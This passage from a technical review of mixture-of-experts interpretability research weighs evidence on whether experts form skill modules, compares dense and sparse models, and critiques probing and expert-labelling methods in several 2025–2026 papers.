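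This causal evidence is limited, since the paper reports only a few examples and no success rates. One of its main claims is that Expert C grasped in a task where the router had never used it, yet an earlier passage describes the router using Expert C repeatedly in the same task. The letters may refer to different experts in different places, but the discrepancy makes it hard to tell whether the skill carried over to a new setting. Shah and colleagues also didn't test whether the robot could still grasp without the grasping expert. Two experts grasped the mug, so removing either one might have made little difference.

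Other robot studies give mixed evidence. *LAR-MoE* (2026) trained a robot to help a surgeon hold a segment of bowel. In one randomly chosen run, the switches between experts closely matched the surgeon's division of the procedure into phases, although training used no such division. This comparison involved no intervention on the experts. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) let each expert control the robot alone and found that a single expert could complete an entire task, though less reliably than all of them together. Those experts specialized in particular phases but weren't limited to them.

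Engineers can also build the separation in. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (Hao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own direction in the space of possible movements, at right angles to the others, and discourages rapid switching between experts. *PERA* (2026) adds new experts to a frozen robot controller, so that switching one off restores the original behaviour exactly. These designs aren't evidence that ordinary training produces skill modules.

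Shah and colleagues' model also differs from a large multimodal model in a way that favours cleanly separated skills. Its router selects one expert for a whole short burst of movement and uses the same expert in every layer. In a model such as Qwen3-VL, the router selects experts again for each token in each of 48 layers, and the selections in one layer need not be related to those in the next.

### Steering towards mathematics experts

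*Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for skill experts in large multimodal models. It starts from the finding that Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% of a set of mathematics problems given as text, but only 87.4% to 89.0% when the same problems were given as pictures of the text. Another language model examined the problems that Qwen3-VL got right as text but wrong as pictures, and classified about 70% of the failures as reasoning errors, where Qwen3-VL had read the problem correctly.

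Xu and colleagues propose that pictures cause the router to select the experts needed for reasoning too rarely. They looked for those experts by comparing how often the router selects each one on mathematical text and on general text, and kept those for which the difference exceeded 30 percentage points. In Qwen3-VL, most of the mathematics experts are in the middle layers, while the experts that respond to pictures of text are mainly near the beginning and end.

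They then raised the scores of the selected experts while the model worked on image questions:

$$r'_k = r_k + \lambda\, s(r),$$

where $r_k$ is the router's score for expert $k$, $s(r)$ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the layer, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for two of the models and 0.2 for the third. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, as in the first section, and the third is a mathematics expert. The standard deviation is 1.12, so its score rises from 0 to 0.56. That still isn't enough to displace the second expert. The method therefore changes the selection only when a mathematics expert was already close to being chosen, although it also gives more weight to those that the router had selected anyway.

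The table shows the average accuracy over six tests and the change in percentage points under three kinds of steering. "Forced" means giving the selected experts the highest score in the layer.

| Model | Unsteered | Subject experts, raised | Random experts, raised | Subject experts, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 28.65 | +2.36 | −0.81 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL | 59.24 | +1.48 | −2.99 | −2.82 |
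| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | +1.17 | −0.79 | −3.25 |

The paper's headline gain is 3.17 points, for Kimi-VL on MathVerse, a test of geometry and graphs. That is about 25 of 788 questions. The gains are small, but all three models improved and random experts didn't help, so the choice of experts matters. The best layers and strengths vary by model and have to be found by trial, so the reported gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on fresh tests.

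In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues selected experts using school arithmetic and raised them on MathVerse. Qwen3-VL gained only 0.25 points, compared with 1.91 when the experts were selected using MathVerse's own text. Llama 4 lost 1.01 points instead of gaining 1.02, while Kimi-VL still gained 1.90, compared with 3.17. Arithmetic and geometry evidently draw on partly different experts, so "mathematics" may be too broad to count as one skill, even when a method of selecting experts works.

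Similar steering helps with foreign languages. Bandarkar and colleagues selected mathematics experts using one set of English problems, then increased or forced their use on a separate set of similar problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points in three models, but English accuracy fell slightly in all three. This fits the idea of a distracted router, since English problems already reach the right experts and steering can't improve their routing. Presenting a problem as a picture may cause a similar routing difficulty to translating it into Bengali.

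None of this shows that the mathematics experts are a module. If raising an expert's score improves mathematics, that expert can contribute to mathematics, but others may contribute just as much. Xu and colleagues didn't remove the experts or check how raising their scores affected unrelated abilities. They also acknowledge that they haven't firmly established the causal role of routing in the failures. Bandarkar and colleagues did suppress experts, and found that suppressing task experts had little effect in the outer layers but caused a large drop in performance in the middle layers. The reverse held for multilingual experts. This is closer to a test of whether the experts are necessary, but the paper gives no figures and doesn't report whether suppressing one kind of expert spared the other ability.

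### Narrow behaviours and general abilities

The failures in Command A+ are compatible with the successes in robots and steering because the experiments tested different properties. The Command A+ experiments tested whether a family of experts was necessary for one skill but not for others. The robot experiments tested whether experts produced a certain movement when given control, and the steering experiments tested whether experts helped when the router used them more. A group of experts can pass either of the last two tests even if other parts of the model could do the same thing.

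The pattern suggests that narrow, repeated behaviours separate more readily than general abilities. Letting go of a mug is much the same movement every time, and the robot doesn't grasp and release at the same moment. General reasoning has no such boundaries, since one sentence of a solution may require grammar, arithmetic and a remembered fact. Results at a still smaller scale fit this account. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), silencing one expert cut the probability that a model completed "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" with "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Herbst and colleagues likewise label experts by fine-grained task rather than broad subject.

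The languages in Command A+ are the main difficulty for this account, because Arabic, Spanish and Chinese are about equally broad but got three different results. Breadth is also confounded with nearly everything else in these comparisons. The robot models are smaller, handle a few tasks and choose one expert at a time, and their developers show the experts that are easiest to interpret. To isolate breadth, someone would have to apply the Command A+ rule within one model to nested skills, such as adding two numbers, arithmetic and mathematics as a whole.

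The Command A+ test also used only text, and nobody has applied its rule to a skill that involves images. Reading text in pictures is the obvious candidate, because it was the only ability that clearly suffered in all three multimodal models when Ge and colleagues silenced every routed expert at image positions. Arabic would make a good first case. An experimenter could find a multimodal model's Arabic family from written text alone, remove it, and ask the model to read Arabic and English street signs. If the model could still read the English signs but not the Arabic ones, the family would serve a skill that extends beyond the text tokens used to find it.

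## Are dense models already modular?

The claim that conditional computation makes a model modular is causal, and studying MoE models alone can't establish it. Suppose an MoE model has a group of experts needed only for Arabic. If a dense model trained on the same text has a group of neurons needed only for Arabic, the MoE layers weren't necessary for the separation and account only for whatever they add to it. Csordás and colleagues found nearly perfect modules in small dense networks, which have no router. It is less obvious that large dense models form modules, or that MoE models do so to a greater degree.

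A dense model doesn't come in ready-made pieces, so researchers have to find the pieces first. They can do this because a feed-forward layer is a sum over its $m$ neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Here $w_i$ and $v_i$ are neuron $i$'s input and output weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. We can sort the neurons into any groups, and the groups' outputs will still add up to the same result.

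### Experts found after training

Many older transformers use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the output. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that in a fine-tuned T5 language model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Larger versions of T5 activated an even smaller share.

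They used this to turn the dense model into an MoE model after training. For every pair of neurons, they multiplied the two activations on each input where both were positive and added up the products. They then split each layer into groups of 32 neurons so that neurons with high totals tended to be in the same group. They trained a small network to predict which groups an input would activate most, and computed only those. The models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters for each input.

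So ordinary training can produce a layer that behaves much like an MoE layer, and conditional computation then only skips computation that would have contributed nothing. But neurons that are active together need not share a recognisable function. The team fine-tuned each model on a single task before testing it on that task, so these results don't show whether different skills use different groups of neurons. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) applied the idea in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* by fine-tuning standard language models as MoE models without adding parameters.

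### T5 beside Switch Transformer

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked whether such groups have functions, and applied the same analysis to a dense and a sparse model. The dense model was T5. They sorted the neurons in each of its layers into 16 groups by the method above, without changing the model's computation. The sparse model was a Switch Transformer with 16 experts per MoE layer.

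They tested neurons on 576 small classification problems of three kinds. Semantic problems involve identifying which of two senses a word has in a sentence, knowledge problems involve judging whether a stated fact is true, and task problems come from standard tests, such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each problem, they scored every neuron by how well its highest activation in a text separated the two classes, then kept the top 1% of neurons in each layer. A group counts as functional if it contains significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

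The table shows the percentage of groups that are functional. The number in brackets is how concentrated the top neurons are in those groups relative to an even spread, and it is counted as zero where no group is functional.

| Model and grouping | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35% (1.5) | 26% (1.6) | 22% (1.6) |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 23% (1.0) | 5% (0.7) | 0.3% (0.1) |
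| T5, groups found after training | 34% (2.0) | 21% (2.7) | 12% (3.3) |
| T5, random groups | 25% (1.2) | 6% (1.0) | 0.7% (0.2) |

In both models, the real groups beat random ones, clearly for knowledge and tasks and modestly for word senses. Switch Transformer has more functional groups, but T5's are more concentrated. Neither difference is good evidence of an effect of routing, because the groups also differ in size and in how they were formed. Each expert in Switch Transformer is a full feed-forward network, while each group in T5 is a sixteenth of one. A larger group gives the statistical test more neurons, so weaker concentrations become significant. This alone could produce more functional groups with a lower average concentration. T5 also had an advantage because the method grouped its neurons by similar activity after training, and such neurons tend to do well on the same problems.

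Zhang and colleagues then divided T5's layers more finely, into 96 groups each. In the last four layers, they added random noise to the 10% of groups that scored highest on four classification tasks. These were about 3% of all the groups in the model, yet average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of individually chosen neurons reduced accuracy less. The groups are evidently necessary for classification, but accuracy also fell on five datasets that weren't used to select them, and the experiment didn't test whether any other function survived.

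Zhang and colleagues restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer to either functional experts or an equal number of other experts, then fine-tuned the model. The average score was 74.5 with the functional experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. The gap may be so small because the remaining experts could learn the missing experts' functions during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues say that the disturbances in the two models are not comparable.

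Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model from scratch and tracked their functional groups. The groups appeared early in both, but their number fluctuated more in Switch Transformer and took longer to stabilize. The researchers suspect this is because unselected experts receive no gradient. If so, conditional computation may at first make functional groups harder to form.

### Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

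The best evidence for modules in large dense models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda (2026). They studied six dense text models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate these four domains with separate networks in the human brain.

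Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron $i$, Han and colleagues computed an attribution score,

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on the original or the alternative problem, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative one. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and $m$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and the answer depends on that response. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

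The score only estimates a neuron's effect, so they also intervened on the neurons. They took the top neurons for one task, then ran the model on a different task with those neurons set to the activations they would have had on the alternative problem. The middle columns of the table show the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The last two columns show the loss in Qwen2.5-32B alone when they set the neurons to zero instead.

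| Domain of the neurons | Swapped, same domain | Swapped, other domains | Zeroed, same domain | Zeroed, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The language neurons are highly selective, and the pattern holds in every domain, although the difference for social reasoning isn't statistically significant in the six-model average. None of these models has a router, so this kind of separation doesn't require conditional computation.

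The zeroing results are a reason for some caution, though. Swapping activations gives the model misleading information, which is more disruptive than removing them. Zeroing the neurons instead lowers the model's scores on related tasks by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, so the rest of the network can mostly do these tasks without them.

Each domain looks like a family of partly overlapping sets of neurons rather than a single compact set. Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on either task's list, so two lists of equal length with 12.9% overlap share about 23% of their neurons. The reasoning sets mostly lie in the same middle and late layers.

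Some of the shared neurons may also produce a type of answer rather than carry out a type of reasoning. Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last position before the answer, where many formal tasks require a number. They checked that similar wording didn't explain the overlap, but they compared only the prompts, not the answers. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model that can do the language tasks but fails at most of the reasoning tasks, and found only weak separation, nearly all of it due to language. The pattern therefore isn't simply built into the datasets.

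The selectivity depends heavily on how many neurons the experimenter disturbs. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 0.1% lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 outside it, while swapping the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6. At 5%, the average loss outside the domain was 0.39 times the loss within it. That would exceed the limit of one third that Salomone and colleagues set for Command A+, even though they applied their limit to the largest side effect rather than the average. Their expert families contained an eighth of the routed experts, 125 times the share of neurons in Han's main experiment. We therefore can't conclude that dense models are more modular from the fact that four domains separated in Han's study and only Arabic clearly did in Command A+.

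A closer counterpart in MoE models is a set of neurons drawn from many experts. In six models, Zhou and colleagues silenced the 10% of neurons that contributed most on Chinese exam questions. Accuracy on two Chinese exams was then between 24% and 47%. However, they tested each domain's set of neurons only on that domain.

Han and colleagues attribute the separation to interference. If two skills used the same neurons, learning one would disturb the other, and a problem requiring both would mix up their signals. The training loss of a dense model doesn't penalise active neurons, so these models lack the reason some neuroscientists have proposed for specialisation in brains, which is that keeping most neurons silent saves energy. Interference, if it is the cause, should affect dense and MoE models alike.

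### One task, two circuits

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied how three dense models process images and text: Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma-3. They built five tasks, each with a textual and a visual version, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. For each version they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserves over 80% of the model's performance when activations from a different prompt replace those of all other components. This method starts from the whole model and tests whether a subset of its components is sufficient for the task.

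The textual and visual circuits shared only about 18% of their components. Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position in the input and corrected the overlap for chance, so zero is the overlap expected between random circuits of the same size.

| Position | Overlap between circuits | Does the circuit still work with the other version's part? |
|---|---|---|
| The image or the text that replaces it | About 0% | No |
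| The question | 12% | Yes |
| The last position, before the answer | 38% | Yes |

The two circuits therefore differ in function only where they process the picture or its textual equivalent. At the question, the model uses mostly different components for the two versions, but either set can do the other's job, so low overlap doesn't imply different functions here. When several components are interchangeable, small differences in their scores can decide which ones end up in the smallest circuit. Nikankin and colleagues also didn't remove a visual circuit to see whether the textual task survived, so they haven't shown selective necessity.

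Qwen2-VL's language component started out as a text-only model, while Gemma-3's was trained on text and images from the beginning. Both show the separation, so it isn't just a result of adding images to an already trained language model.

The vectors for an image come to resemble those for the equivalent text only in later layers, after the question and answer positions have already used the image vectors. Nikankin and colleagues copied the late image vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on the visual tasks by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. They searched for the best pair of layers, which may exaggerate the gain, but doing the same to text usually helped less.

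Xu and colleagues propose that MoE models do worse on problems shown as pictures because the pictures make the router less likely to select the experts needed for reasoning. Dense models have the same kind of gap but no router, so routing can't be the whole explanation.

### Dense multimodal models cut into experts

In *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for experts in two dense multimodal models that were already trained. They divided each layer of LLaVA-NeXT into 256 groups of neurons with similar input weights, and each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, which also handles sound, into 296. For each token, they ranked all the groups by activity relative to others in the same layer and recorded which came near the top.

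A group counted as specific to a modality if it was active at least 10 percentage points more often for that modality than for another. Qwen2.5-Omni had more groups specific to vision than to audio, and the fewest specific to text. The vision and audio groups were mainly in the early and middle layers. Groups that were often active for all three modalities were rare in the earliest layers, and the most active of them were deep in the network.

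Ge and colleagues attributed the image traffic of vision-exclusive experts to load balancing, but a dense model has no loads to balance and still has groups that respond more to images. Load balancing may amplify a difference that would exist without it.

Wu and colleagues also tested what the groups do by keeping only some of them. The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni's scores with only the shared groups, the shared groups plus one modality's groups, and the full model. The percentages are shares of the feed-forward parameters.

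| Test | Shared only (82%) | With text (86%) | With vision (88%) | With audio (86%) | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense, text) | 61.5 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, text) | 78.5 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| MMStar (images) | 55.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| POPE (images) | 61.5 | 65.9 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
| VocalSound (audio) | 87.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
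| MELD (audio) | 46.8 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 56.3 |

Of the three additions, the groups for the test's own modality always helped most. But the vision groups raised the score on written arithmetic by 5.2 points, nearly as much as the text groups (5.8), although there were more of them. Groups often used for images can evidently also help with arithmetic that involves no image.

The closest comparison to removing vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL is keeping only the shared, text and audio groups. Removing the vision groups and a few unclassified ones lowered the model's score by 2.2 points on MMStar and 3.6 on POPE, but also by 3.1 on GSM8K. Neither dense nor MoE models seem to divide cleanly into modality modules, because the parts that respond most to images are also used for other tasks. The comparison is loose, because Wu and colleagues allowed their vision groups to be active on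 text, whereas the experts that Ge and colleagues removed almost never processed it.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The studies of dense and MoE models differ in training data, model size, tasks and methods of intervention, so we can't compare their results directly. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same data for the same number of tokens and give them identical attention layers.

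Parameters are harder to match, because no single dense model can equal an MoE model in both active and total parameters. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 neurons in 128 experts, and each token uses 6,144 of them. The comparison would therefore need two dense models, one with 6,144 neurons per layer to match the active parameters and one with 98,304 to match the total. If the MoE model had more selective groups than the small dense model but not the large one, its extra capacity could explain the difference. If it had more than both, conditional computation would be the better explanation. Adding an MoE model with a random routing table would help separate the effect of a learned router from that of sparsity alone.

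The pieces removed must also be the same size, measured as a fraction of the layer. Matching the number of neurons wouldn't work for all the models, because sixteen experts contain 12,288 neurons, twice as many as a whole layer of the small dense model. An eighth of the layer would be 768 neurons in the small dense model and 12,288 in the other two. The experimenter should silence these neurons in the same way in every model, which rules out re-routing, since a dense model can't send a token to a substitute.

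In the MoE model, the experimenter should test both whole experts and the groups found by applying the dense model's grouping method without regard to expert boundaries. If only the second kind of group were selective, the MoE model would have modules, but they wouldn't be its experts.

Let $L_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy lost on a group's own skill when the group is gone, $L_{\text{other}}$ the average loss on other skills, and $R_{\text{own}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$ the same losses for random groups of equal size. A simple measure of selectivity is

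$$M = (L_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{own}}) - (L_{\text{other}} - R_{\text{other}}).$$

Suppose that removing an MoE model's Arabic group lowers its score by 30 points on Arabic and 6 elsewhere, while removing a random group lowers both by 5. Then $M$ is 24. If $M$ is 20 for a matched dense model, conditional computation has added 4 of the 24 points of selectivity. The models should also be about equally good at the tasks, because the GPT-2 result suggests that separation depends on ability. Otherwise an MoE model could look more modular just because it had learned more.

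No study appears to have made this comparison for modularity. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* has the right kind of controls, since it compares MoE and dense models at equal active computation and at equal total parameters, but it measures perplexity. With 48 active neurons per token, the MoE model had a perplexity of 298.9 and the dense model 302.2. Herbst and colleagues compared how many concepts neurons respond to in dense and MoE models, which is a different property from whether a group of neurons is separable.

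The comparison of T5 with Switch Transformer is the closest to a controlled comparison of dense and MoE models, since it used the same functions, the same test for functional groups and the same number of groups per layer for both. But it didn't match total parameters or group size, and its two interventions were too different to compare. EMO might be a good starting point for a better-controlled comparison, because it already has a standard MoE counterpart with the same architecture and training data. The missing controls are two dense models, one with EMO's 1 billion active parameters and one with its total of 14 billion.

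## What sparsity and modularity each offer interpretability

People who hope that MoE models will be easier to interpret usually base that hope on either sparsity or modularity. Some expect sparse routing alone to make a model's parts easier to read, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Others expect modularity to help more, by letting researchers explain, search, edit and monitor a model piece by piece. A model could have readable parts without being modular, or be modular without having readable parts. For example, its neurons might each respond to a single concept even though every skill draws on thousands of them. Engineers might also be able to remove a module without disrupting the rest of the model, yet still find the module's internal workings hard to understand.

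### Superposition

A neuron is easiest to interpret if it is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one concept. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in small networks.

Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of concepts,

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + b,$$

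where $f_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present and $b$ is a constant. With $m$ neurons, at most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can still fit three concepts into two neurons by placing their directions 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, a readout along the second direction gives cos 120° = −0.5. A ReLU turns this false signal into zero, so there is no error. If the first two concepts are present together, each readout gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but each neuron responds to at least two of them.

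Conditional computation offers another way to store rare concepts. In a dense network, a neuron reserved for a rare concept wastes most of its computation, but an MoE layer can put that neuron in an expert that seldom runs. Concepts in different experts also can't interfere with each other inside an expert, which makes it easier to give each its own direction.

### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on artificial data. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers that represent independent concepts. A concept is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Expert $e$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

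$$\hat{x}^e = \operatorname{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big).$$

Column $i$ of $W^e$ has a length near 1 if the expert stores concept $i$ and near 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squares of all the entries is therefore roughly the number of stored concepts, and dividing it by $m$ gives the number of concepts per dimension. If this exceeds 1, the expert is using superposition.

With 100 concepts, a dense model with 20 dimensions stored more concepts per dimension than MoE models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The MoE models stored about one concept per dimension, and fewer as the number of experts rose.

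The trend among the MoE models is less secure than the contrast with the dense one. To average over experts, Chaudhari and colleagues use

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m},$$

where $\|W^e\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. They describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average weight after rescaling. Probabilities of use sum to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives a proper average. Rescaled weights sum to 1, so dividing by $k$ makes the result too small. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts have $k$ = 1, 2 and 5. If the calculation used rescaled weights, the measure would tend to fall with the number of experts even if superposition stayed the same.

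The dense model had more superposition, but it reconstructed its inputs more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Less superposition also doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, which each represent a single concept. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" for concepts that overlap little, but two concepts can lie at right angles and still share neurons, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do.

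Even in these simple networks, 461 of 1,000 experts from 100 models with ordinary random starting weights stored no concept cleanly, and 387 stored exactly one. When that one concept was the only one present, the router selected its expert 67% of the time, compared with about 10% on average, so clean storage and routing were associated. Chaudhari and colleagues also show that an MoE model could avoid superposition completely by having an expert for every combination of concepts that can occur together. With 100 concepts and at most five present at once, that would take $\binom{100}{5}$, or 75,287,520, experts.

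The toy model has no attention and no language, and real concepts aren't independent. It gives a reason to expect cleaner neurons in MoE models, but testing this requires measuring the neurons in real models.

### Single neurons in twelve models

Herbst and colleagues made that measurement on six dense and six MoE language models. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only $k$ neurons (a different $k$ from the router's). For each neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$, they computed the difference between its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it:

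$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept absent}]\,\big|.$$

They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trained a classifier on those alone, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 elements of code and 10 surface features, such as whether a token contains a digit. None is a school subject or a skill. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tokens the classifier flags that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that it flags).

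The MoE models did better in all four categories. Their advantage was largest at $k = 1$, where their experts often came close to their best score while the dense models scored poorly. To check whether MoE models benefit just from having more parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about seven billion parameters, and OLMoE had much cleaner neurons even though it uses only one billion parameters on each token.

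The neurons were also cleaner in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8 experts per token, scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing drives the effect. In their lay summary, they go further and claim that the industry's move towards sparser models is making AI "more transparent by design".

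### Two advantages for the experts

The comparison favours the experts in two ways unrelated to how clean their neurons are. First, each expert's probe was given only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, while a dense layer's probe had to sort all of them. If the router has already sent most of the confusing tokens elsewhere, the expert's neuron has fewer of them to separate. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they used it deliberately to measure each expert on the inputs it receives, but the result then describes the router and the neuron together.

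The filter can also inflate F1 directly. The team balanced the tokens with and without the concept before filtering, but describes no rebalancing afterwards. If a share $\pi$ of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

This is 0.67 for a balanced set but 0.95 if 90% of the expert's tokens have the concept. An expert that receives mostly verbs could therefore appear to have an excellent verb neuron even if none of its neurons distinguished verbs from other words.

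The MoE models' other advantage is that they offer more probes to choose from. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. The best was chosen from 32 candidates in OLMo-7B, 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Suppose every probe has a true score of 0.80 and random error has a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 32 would score about 0.86 by luck, and the best of 1,024 about 0.90.

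Random error should also be larger for the experts, because their probes are tested on fewer tokens. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, with a quarter reserved for testing, so a dense layer's probe had 1,250 test tokens. After the filter, the average expert would have about 156 in OLMoE and 78 in Qwen3. Sparser routing usually means more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, and both would make neurons in sparser models look less polysemantic even if they weren't.

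The paper controls for neither the filter nor the choice among experts. Its OLMo comparison holds the total number of parameters roughly constant, but not the number of neurons. OLMoE has about 1,049,000 small neurons, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 larger ones. A fairer test would probe the dense model on the same filtered tokens and select from as many groups of neurons as there are experts. It would also select the best group on one set of tokens and report that group's score on another.

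Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They repeated the comparison with 20 concepts related to users' preferences, such as whether a response should be formal or casual, and again found an advantage for MoE models. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tokens with the concept and tokens without it, so always answering "yes" scores only 50%. They also had about 50,000 tokens per class before filtering, which makes high scores by chance less likely. But they too probed only routed tokens, and they chose the best expert by its score on the test data.

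*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used a different method, training a single dictionary of features to reconstruct the activations of both an MoE model and a dense one. It found fewer features specific to the MoE than to the dense model, and the MoE-specific features were active more often than the shared ones. One might expect them to be active less often if sparse routing produced narrower concepts throughout. But this method doesn't measure individual neurons, and the paper warns that crosscoders need more work before they can properly compare such different architectures.

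Sparse routing probably makes neurons somewhat easier to interpret, since the toy model gives a reason to expect this and two sets of probes support it. The size of the effect is unknown. The measurements all come from text, so they don't show whether an expert's neurons respond cleanly to anything in an image.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit to explain. Because a router can select an expert that adds almost nothing, they measured an expert's activity on a token $x$ by the length of its weighted output, $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, where $g_i$ is the router's weight. For each expert, they collected short passages where its activity was highest and the words its output made more likely. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 passages. They tested the label by having a second model use it to distinguish ten new passages where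 the expert was highly active from ten where other experts were.

They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5 and three of Qwen3, roughly 1,100 in total. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. For example, one OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes the rules and statistics of role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran.

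From such labels, Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts are fine-grained task specialists rather than broad subject specialists or simple processors of word types. To support this, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters departed from the layer's average, with 0 meaning no difference and 1 meaning no overlap. The bracket expert receives almost any kind of token but promotes a very narrow set. Between 10 and 5,000 clusters, its score rose from 0.012 to 0.065 for the tokens it received and from 0.049 to 0.349 for the tokens it promoted.

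Across the deeper layers of OLMoE, the scores for promoted words were also far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But dividing categories more finely can only raise such a score, apart from small effects of where the cluster boundaries fall. The low score with 10 clusters would be better evidence if those clusters corresponded to subjects. The paper's only example is a cluster of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", so an expert in biology might also score low on these clusters.

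Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method under harder conditions. They used ordinary passages that the model had routed to an expert, not just those with the expert's strongest outputs, and made only 15% of the test passages positive, close to the real rate. The average F1 was 0.383 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.305 for OLMoE, where 19% of the experts scored zero. A simple list of an expert's most common tokens did better on OLMoE, at 0.342.

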